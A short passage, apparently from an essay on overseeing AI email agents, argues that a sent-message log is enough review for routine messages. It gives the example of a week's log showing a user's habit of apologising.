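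For routine messages that are easy to correct, such as moving a meeting or confirming a delivery, a log is enough. Reading a log can also reveal patterns that people tend to miss when they approve drafts one at a time. The woman who is trying to stop apologising might approve each of her agent's emails because a single "sorry" looks polite, but if she reads a week of sent messages together, she will see thirty of them.
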